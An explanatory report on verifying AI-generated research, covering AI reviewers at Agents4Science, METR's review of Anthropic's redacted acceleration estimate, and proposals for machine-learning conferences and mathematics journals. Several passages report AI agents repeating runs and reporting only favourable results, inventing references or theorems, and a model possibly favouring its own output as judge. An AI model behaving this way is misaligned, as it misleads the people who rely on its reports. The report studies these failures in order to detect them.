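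Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, though that agent found a real-world dataset. Stronger models have since appeared.

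### When AI systems judge the results

Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully. That takes a lot of expert time, so laboratories and conferences may be tempted to let AI systems do some of the judging. But a model might favour its own output over better human work, so a laboratory that used it to choose between the two could end up with the worse analysis. Hiding who wrote each version might not help if the model recognizes its own style, so a person should make at least some of these comparisons.

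Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, let AI systems make the first cut. Every paper had to have an AI system as its main author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report what happened to the 315 submissions:

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 315 |
| Complete enough for review by three language models | 253 |
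| Average AI score of at least 4 out of 6, so sent to a human expert | 79 |
| Accepted | 48 |

The three AI reviewers used the same instructions but differed greatly in severity. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4's 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.2. On the 79 papers that people also read, Gemini's scores differed from the human ones by 2.7 points on average, compared with about one point for each of the others. The organizers averaged the raw scores, so Gemini's high scores had too much influence. A 6 from Gemini was enough to send a paper to a human expert even if the other two each gave it a 3. The organizers could have reduced this problem by subtracting each reviewer's average from its scores before combining them.

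Gemini called one paper "technically flawless". The human reviewer suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable ones, but couldn't tell which from the paper. The AI reviewers were more useful for finding contradictions within a paper. One found a statistic reported as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A separate program searched the web for every reference, and in more than half of the complete submissions it flagged at least one as possibly invented.

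No human expert reviewed the 174 papers that the AI reviewers scored below 4, so the conference can't show how many good papers it missed. Experts could have roughly estimated that number by reading a random 20 of the 174, which would have added only about a quarter to their work.

AI checkers have improved a lot since then. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested them on studies of government policies. In July 2026 the best model found 99% of known errors, up from about 83% in February and about 30% eighteen months earlier. The 99% figure comes from a test with one known error per paper. They measured false alarms with an older model, so it is unclear how many the best model raises. A checker that sees only the finished paper would also have no direct way to find runs the authors left out.

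### METR and Anthropic's redacted evidence

Some experimental claims depend on records that the public can't see. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models in use that July posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

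METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, or roughly 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

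Using an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but said this was very uncertain.

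Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't reassess METR's judgement.

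Readers cannot recheck that judgement, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have reached a different figure from the same records. Anthropic could give a second group the same access and ask it to write down its estimate before seeing METR's. This would take perhaps another 1,100 hours, but the claim matters for more than the reputation of one company. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that faster AI research could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and to make them safe.

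### Register the comparison first

Authors can prevent some of these problems by registering a plan for the final comparison before they run it. The plan would list the rival method, the data, the training time, the measure of success and the number of runs. A referee could compare it with the paper in minutes.

Fixing the training time matters most in these cases. It helped cut Sol's apparent gain from 35% to 15% of SDPO's gain. In the personality study, the agent eventually gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and this overturned the paper's main claim. Neither study compared registered experiments with unregistered ones, so the evidence shows only that the choice of comparison can change the result. Registration also doesn't make an experiment informative. When Kirgis and colleagues reran the TabPFN test, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses and honestly reported that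 they had failed, but its experiments were still too small.

The plan should also say how many projects the authors are running. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only the acceptances.

### Release the code and the full log

Epoch learned from the agents' transcripts why they had repeated their training runs. Similar records would have helped the Agents4Science reviewer who suspected selective reporting. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares reviews of AI-run research with and without access to the underlying files. Reviewers who had the files found three kinds of failure, and the paper warns against relying on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, by itself. That tool was also the most lenient reviewer available to the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where it recommended accepting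 early drafts.

Authors should submit the log exactly as their software recorded it, because a selection of entries could omit the same runs that the paper omits. A model can search a long log for repeated runs and list them for a referee to confirm. Authors do need to remove passwords before submitting the log. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent put an access token, which works like a password, into its project files.

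### Hold back some test data

Conferences that run competitions or benchmarks can keep part of the test data secret and run each finished method on it once. The choice of data matters. In the TabPFN paper, the detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A conference that kept real examples secret would have exposed this difference without needing an expert to read the paper.

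Secret data stops authors from tuning a method to particular test questions, but only if they get few attempts. It can't show that a method is new. GPT-6 Astra might well have got good results on secret data, because it was rebuilding a method that works. To test for invention, organizers need an unpublished answer, as Kirgis and colleagues had.

### Rerun a random sample

Held-back data also doesn't correct for a lucky training run, so the checker has to retrain the model with new random settings. This can cost much less than the original research because the checker only needs to repeat the final comparison. If one training run takes 50 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, three new runs of each of the two methods would take 300 GPU-hours and cost $600, a tenth of the computing that Epoch gave each agent.

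In the earlier example, scores vary by about a point from run to run and the paper claims a gain of two points. If a journal requires the new runs to show an average gain of at least one point, it will wrongly confirm a useless method about 11% of the time, and wrongly fail a method with a real two-point gain just as often. A failed rerun should therefore lead to more runs before anyone rejects the paper.

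Rerunning the experiments in all 1,000 such papers at a conference would cost $600,000, but rerunning those in a random 50 would cost only $30,000. If 10 of the 50 failed, the true failure rate would probably be between 11% and 33%. That is precise enough for editors to judge whether most of the papers would pass. The sample should include papers that AI reviewers scored badly.

Rerunning 5% of papers would not deter much exaggeration by itself. If an author gains G from an undetected inflated result and loses P when a rerun exposes it, exaggerating benefits the author on average unless 0.05P is greater than 0.95G, which requires a penalty more than 19 times the gain. If penalties are lighter, the conference should also rerun the papers most likely to influence other work, and count those separately so they don't distort the estimate from the random sample.

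Checkers can also sample results within a paper. If 5 of its 20 reported results are wrong, a checker who reruns 4 at random has a 72% chance of including at least one wrong result. The checker must choose the 4, and only after the authors have submitted everything.

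## What mathematics journals could change

Unlike machine learning conferences, mathematics journals can ask authors for a proof that a computer can check completely. Mathematicians disagree about when editors should demand one. They have also proposed changing what authors disclose, what earns credit, where checking happens and who pays for it.

### Submissions, refusals and waiting times

arXiv received 4,040 mathematics papers in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, a rise of 56%. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, gives these figures and expects the wave to reach journals a few weeks later. He is a professor at the University of Birmingham, and he estimates that with AI he could produce two minor but useful papers a day and still read them carefully. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, reports that monthly submissions have almost doubled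 since 2025 in the most affected fields, such as combinatorics.

Journals have published few figures of their own. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) writes that several have stopped evaluating new manuscripts, citing the editorial board of *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*. The journal's publisher, EDP Sciences, used milder words in its *ESAIM* notice, which refers to "action to address increasing manuscript submissions".

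Authors already waited a long time for acceptance before the surge. *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* (Goldman, 2026) quotes median times from submission to acceptance that range from 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics* to 17.0 months at the *Annals of Applied Probability*, based on the American Mathematical Society's 2025 report. These figures are too old to show how AI affected waiting times in 2026, but they suggest that journals had little spare capacity.

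Public data on how often referees refuse are even scarcer. Weinreich (2026) writes in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that editors often struggle to find a single referee, even for excellent papers. Craven expects more refusals, because editors will avoid asking people who mass-produce AI papers and will send more requests to everyone else. He adds that mathematicians referee partly because others referee their papers, and an AI system never referees in return. Goldman has already decided to stop spending hours on tedious checks, especially for journals that won't let him use a language model.

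### The rules so far

The rules that mathematicians describe mostly concern disclosure and confidentiality. *Hostages* (2026) reports that some editorial boards recommend refereeing AI-written papers without AI, and calls this unfeasible. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) similarly criticizes economics journals that forbid referees to upload submissions to a model. Its author judged from several referees' reports that none of the referees had read the proofs, and thinks a competent person with a frontier model would usually do better.

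The bans protect unpublished work. CoNRS Section 2, a French committee that evaluates researchers, says in its *Note on the use of generative AI models* (2026) that giving a colleague's document to an AI tool without explicit consent is unacceptable. Journals could ask for that consent on the submission form. This would take almost no effort, and referees could then use a model openly.

None of these rules explains how a referee should establish that an AI-written proof is correct.

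### Riehl's proposal

Emily Riehl suggested a much stricter rule in a 2025 talk. Mathematicians would accept an AI-generated text as a proof only if it came with formal definitions, theorems and proofs as well as an ordinary written explanation. Human referees would still vet all of it, according to Blanchard's (2025) summary, *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math*.

Riehl defended the proposal in a forum thread, *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025). She deliberately asks more of AI than of people, because the evidence for a human proof includes more than the written text. Its author can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake.

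*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) gives another reason to want formal proofs. Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the wrong one. He would prefer a system that wrote only ten papers a year, each with a formal proof. He concedes that human papers contain errors too, but readers can judge them partly by style and technique, which are little help when one system writes everything. Errors also accumulate, so if a theorem depends on 50 of the first system's papers, the chance that all of them are right is only about 61%.

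In Buzzard's thread, the mathematician Timothy Chow objected that the line between human and AI proofs is blurred. He had once sat on a committee that gave a prize to a proof that depended on a Mathematica notebook, and asked whether Riehl's rule would have disqualified it. He also thought the rule would encourage lying, because authors could avoid months of work with a proof assistant by denying that they had used a model.

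Formalization has become much easier since Chow wrote, so honesty about a proof's origin would now mean less extra work for an author. But a journal can remove the incentive to lie by deciding when to ask for a formal proof based on the claim, not on who or what wrote the proof. For example, it could ask for one whenever a paper claims to solve a famous open problem or the referee cannot follow an argument.

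Terence Tao suggested in the same thread that authors might formalize only the most intricate part of a paper and take the easier lemmas as assumptions. Riehl agreed that this would often make sense. Partial formalization takes less work than formalizing everything, but it would not have caught ChatGPT's invented theorem in First Proof, because the author could have listed the theorem as an assumption. The referee would at least have had a short list of assumptions to look up.

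In Blanchard's thread, John Baez said he expects people to generate large numbers of rigorous proofs of boring results if universities or editors come to prize formal proofs. A Lean requirement would not stop these proofs.

### Can formal libraries keep up?

Kontorovich, a number theorist, wrote in September 2025 that he could not even state most theorems of interest to him in Lean, because Mathlib lacked the definitions. If mathematics and formal libraries both grow exponentially, but mathematics grows at a higher rate, the formalized share of mathematics shrinks every year. He believed that mathematics was growing faster, though he measured neither rate, and he saw automation as the only solution.

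Even if libraries grow at a faster rate than the literature, they could take decades to catch up. Suppose a library has 100 results and grows by 20% a year, while the literature has 10,000 and grows by 5%. In the next year the library adds 20 results and the literature adds 500, so the gap widens. At those rates, the library needs about 34 years to catch up. If automation lets the library double every year, it needs about seven years.

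The formal proofs of 2026 look like such a jump. Mathlib had roughly two million lines when Kontorovich wrote, and the formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are each more than six times as long. But line count is a poor measure of progress, since Anthropic's second proof of the Riemann results was much shorter.

These huge files also don't automatically join a shared library. Joseph Myers explained in Buzzard's thread that people who build Mathlib learn which definitions work well together. An AI system might write a thousand proofs using an awkward definition, and tidy each of them, without reporting that the definition should change. The automated formalizations of 2026 showed that people don't have to write formal proofs slowly by hand, but they haven't shown that a shared collection of well-understood definitions can grow as fast as the proofs.

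For a journal, the more relevant figure is the share of its own submissions that can be stated using Mathlib's definitions. A journal could require formal proofs in well-covered fields first. Requiring them in every field would penalize authors who work in fields that few people have formalized.

### Who would check the formal statement?

If journals required authors to formalize their proofs, much of the work of checking correctness would move from referees to authors and computers. Someone other than the author would still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. That takes knowledge of both the subject and Lean, and a referee may have only one.

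Kontorovich expects to learn to read formal statements himself. Until most referees can do so, a journal could appoint a few statement editors who read Lean to work alongside subject referees and compare each formal theorem with the written one. The journal could also ask authors to prove a few tests of their definitions in Lean. A definition of a prime number, for example, should accept 2 and reject 1 and 9. Such tests would expose many careless mistakes before anyone spends time on the paper, though they can't show that a definition is right.

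A referee may need minutes to read a statement that uses only Mathlib's existing definitions, but might spend as long on hundreds of lines of new definitions as on an ordinary proof.

### A public register of open problems

A register reduces this work by settling the formal statement before anyone claims a proof. The Formal Conjectures collection, an open-source project started by Google DeepMind, contains open problems written in Lean with the proofs left blank. An entry for the conjecture that infinitely many primes p have p + 2 prime as well could look like this:

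```
theorem twin_primes :
    {p : ℕ | p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime}.Infinite := by
  sorry
```

Anyone who claims a proof has to replace `sorry` without changing the statement. If experts spend ten hours checking an entry and 50 people later submit proofs, that is 12 minutes of expert time per submission. The experts also check the entry before they know who will benefit.

Problems that ask for an answer need extra care, such as Kontorovich's example of finding all whole numbers with some property. A formal statement that only says such a set exists is trivial to prove, because the author can define the set as all the numbers with that property. Formal Conjectures therefore leaves a separate blank for the answer, and a person still has to judge whether the answer given is informative.

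Register entries can also be wrong, just as the Erdős site worded some problems in ways that allowed trivial solutions. A mistake misleads everyone who uses the entry, so correcting it once helps them all. If a proof works only because an entry is wrong, the journal should therefore send it to the register's maintainers instead of a referee.

An editor could return any claimed proof of a registered problem that does not come with a Lean proof of the registered statement. This would help most with submissions on famous problems, where almost every claim is wrong. It would do little for the rest of the queue because, as Lehalle points out, most papers do not settle a question that mathematicians had already agreed was important. Their authors also have to argue that the question matters.

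The Clay Mathematics Institute already keeps a short list of important problems, but its prize rules assume that mathematicians come to accept a proof by reading it. The rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance, which do not always occur together. Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture, which is not a Clay problem, have been in print for more than two years without gaining general acceptance, whereas the Lean community accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before any journal had published it. Clay could add an official Lean statement for each problem that has a settled definition, and accept a checked proof of that statement as evidence of correctness. Problems without a settled definition, such as Yang–Mills, would still need human judgement.

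### Disclosure and responsibility

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) asks less of authors than Riehl does. It grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration asks authors to add a section to each paper disclosing the tools and computing they used, and to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". Under the declaration, human authors alone remain responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for the citations.

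Disclosing AI use takes authors little time and can help an editor estimate the base rate for a paper, provided authors tell the truth, but it does not check the paper. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls for journals to require detailed disclosures. Authors who expect readers to look down on AI have a reason to leave things out. In Buzzard's thread, Jason Rute recalled a doctoral student who had got a key idea from a language model and did not want to admit it.

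The rule on responsibility could save referees more time if authors took it seriously. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) used AI to prove five results about Banach spaces, a subject they chose partly because they knew it well enough to check the proofs. Authors who follow their example will submit fewer papers than their AI systems could write. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) defends asking authors who use AI for more evidence, on the grounds that these authors have done much less work than others.

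The declaration also recommends that mathematical organizations insist that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed venues. This would add to the backlog, and the declaration does not explain where the additional referees would come from.

### Changing what earns credit

Mathematicians submit many papers because they need publications to get jobs. Harlev describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. If the first person to solve a problem gets nearly all the credit, each author does best by using AI to solve as many problems as possible and spending little time on the writing. Harlev spent three weeks refining an AI-assisted proof with an adviser and worried that someone else would publish first.

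In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving less credit for being first, especially when an AI tool can find the argument with little effort. It recommends more credit for turning a machine's proof into readable mathematics, asking good new questions or maintaining shared libraries. It treats formal proof as a supplement to existing practice and holds authors responsible for their claims even after a formal or AI check.

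Changing what mathematicians get credit for is one of the few proposals that could reduce the number of papers journals receive. But it would make hiring harder, because judging whether someone has explained a subject well takes longer than counting papers. The Harvard report acknowledges that its recommendations may temporarily increase the burden on faculty, and it leaves journal publication for a possible future summit. Progress may be slow. Goldman notes that hiring committees still rely heavily on where candidates publish, even though the International Mathematical Union gave advice in 2014 on how to evaluate individuals.

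### Public examination

*ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes moving some checking out of journals. Trombetti founded ProofForum as a public site where people can post AI-generated proofs and others can find gaps, repair them, trace earlier results or certify that an argument seems correct. The site could record who did what, so that checking would earn visible credit. It could also save computing by showing which problems others had already tried.

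Trombetti has posted AI-written solutions to problems in group theory without checking every detail, partly to see what happens. The main weakness of this approach is that posting an unchecked proof takes minutes, while reading it may take a specialist days. Weinreich doubts that credit will attract enough readers, since checking a flood of AI papers sounds boring. Claims on the Erdős site can also go unread if nobody is interested in them.

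ProofForum could limit this problem by letting people post a new proof only after they have examined somebody else's. An editor could then use its comments as a first screen, though a lack of objections might only mean that nobody had looked. Another new site, Hexagon, screens papers automatically and has a moderator look at them, but does not judge whether they are correct. It therefore gives people somewhere to post papers without reducing the need for referees.

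### A shorter document for referees

In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) suggests that computing researchers submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length that machines could verify. People would read the brief to decide whether the work was worthwhile, and models would check the appendix.

Mathematics journals could ask for a short explanation and a Lean file. Lehalle would have authors identify the steps that prevent a stronger result and the steps that other people could reuse, so that a referee has something specific to assess. But AI can write a persuasive short explanation as easily as a long paper. Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, suggests that if it becomes common, journals should certify that a person understands the work. He admits that this would take an immense amount of time, since explaining one paper in full can fill a graduate course. A half-hour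 conversation about the main steps would take less time, but it would be easier to prepare for.

### Charging for checks

If a report takes ten hours and a referee earns $50 an hour, a journal needs $500 per paper. It could charge authors a deposit of that amount and keep it only if the referee finds the main result wrong. Suppose acceptance is worth G to the author, the deposit is D, and the author thinks the paper has a chance p of being right. Submitting is worthwhile when

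pG > (1 − p)D, or p > D/(G + D).

With G = $2,000 and D = $500, authors would submit only if they thought p was above 20%. That would deter someone who knows a paper is unlikely to succeed, but not someone who wrongly trusts an AI system. It would also exclude some authors without grants, and the journal would have to handle disputes over refunds. Stenberg rejected a similar charge on curl bug reports for much the same reasons.

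Laboratories can more easily afford to pay than individual authors can. First Proof already gives its referees research grants partly funded by AI companies, which Weinreich considers absurd because the referees judge those companies' products. An independent fund could choose the referees and hide the source of the money from them. The Simons Foundation's new $15 million programme has money from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it pays for workshops and access to AI tools (Torres 2026, in *No. 031*). The same amount would buy 30,000 referee reports at $500 each, enough for nearly five months of arXiv's mathematics papers at August's rate.

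Payment would not train new specialists. It might persuade existing ones to accept more requests, at the expense of their teaching or research.

### Where the hours would go

The backlog example from the start of this report can show which proposals save referees' time. A field receives 60 papers a month, each needing ten hours of refereeing, and its referees have 400 hours a month. Suppose six of the ten hours go to checking correctness and four to everything else. All of these figures are invented.

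| Change | Referee hours needed | Work for other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | None |
| Disclosure, which takes 15 minutes to read | 615 | Authors write the disclosures |
| Lean proof with every paper, and two hours to check each statement | 360 | Authors spend 1,200 hours at 20 hours per paper |
| Lean proof only for the six papers on registered problems | 564 | Authors spend 120 hours; others write and check the register |
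| Public examination that removes ten wrong papers | 500 | Volunteers spend 120 hours at two hours per paper |
| New hiring rules that lead to 15 fewer submissions | 450 | Hiring committees read more closely |
| Paid refereeing | 600 | Someone pays $10,000 for the missing 200 hours |

Only compulsory formalization brings the total below 400 hours, but it takes authors five times as many hours as it saves referees. This may still be worthwhile, since an author's time is less scarce than a specialist referee's and AI can do much of the formalizing. The saving depends on the statements being easy to read. If checking one takes more than 2 hours 40 minutes on average, the referees fall behind again.

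They would also fall behind if submissions rose by 56%, as arXiv's did, because 94 papers would need 564 hours even if each came with a Lean proof. A journal would then have to ask for a quick opinion on each paper's importance before anyone checks a formal statement. If that opinion ruled out half the papers, the rest would need 282 hours.
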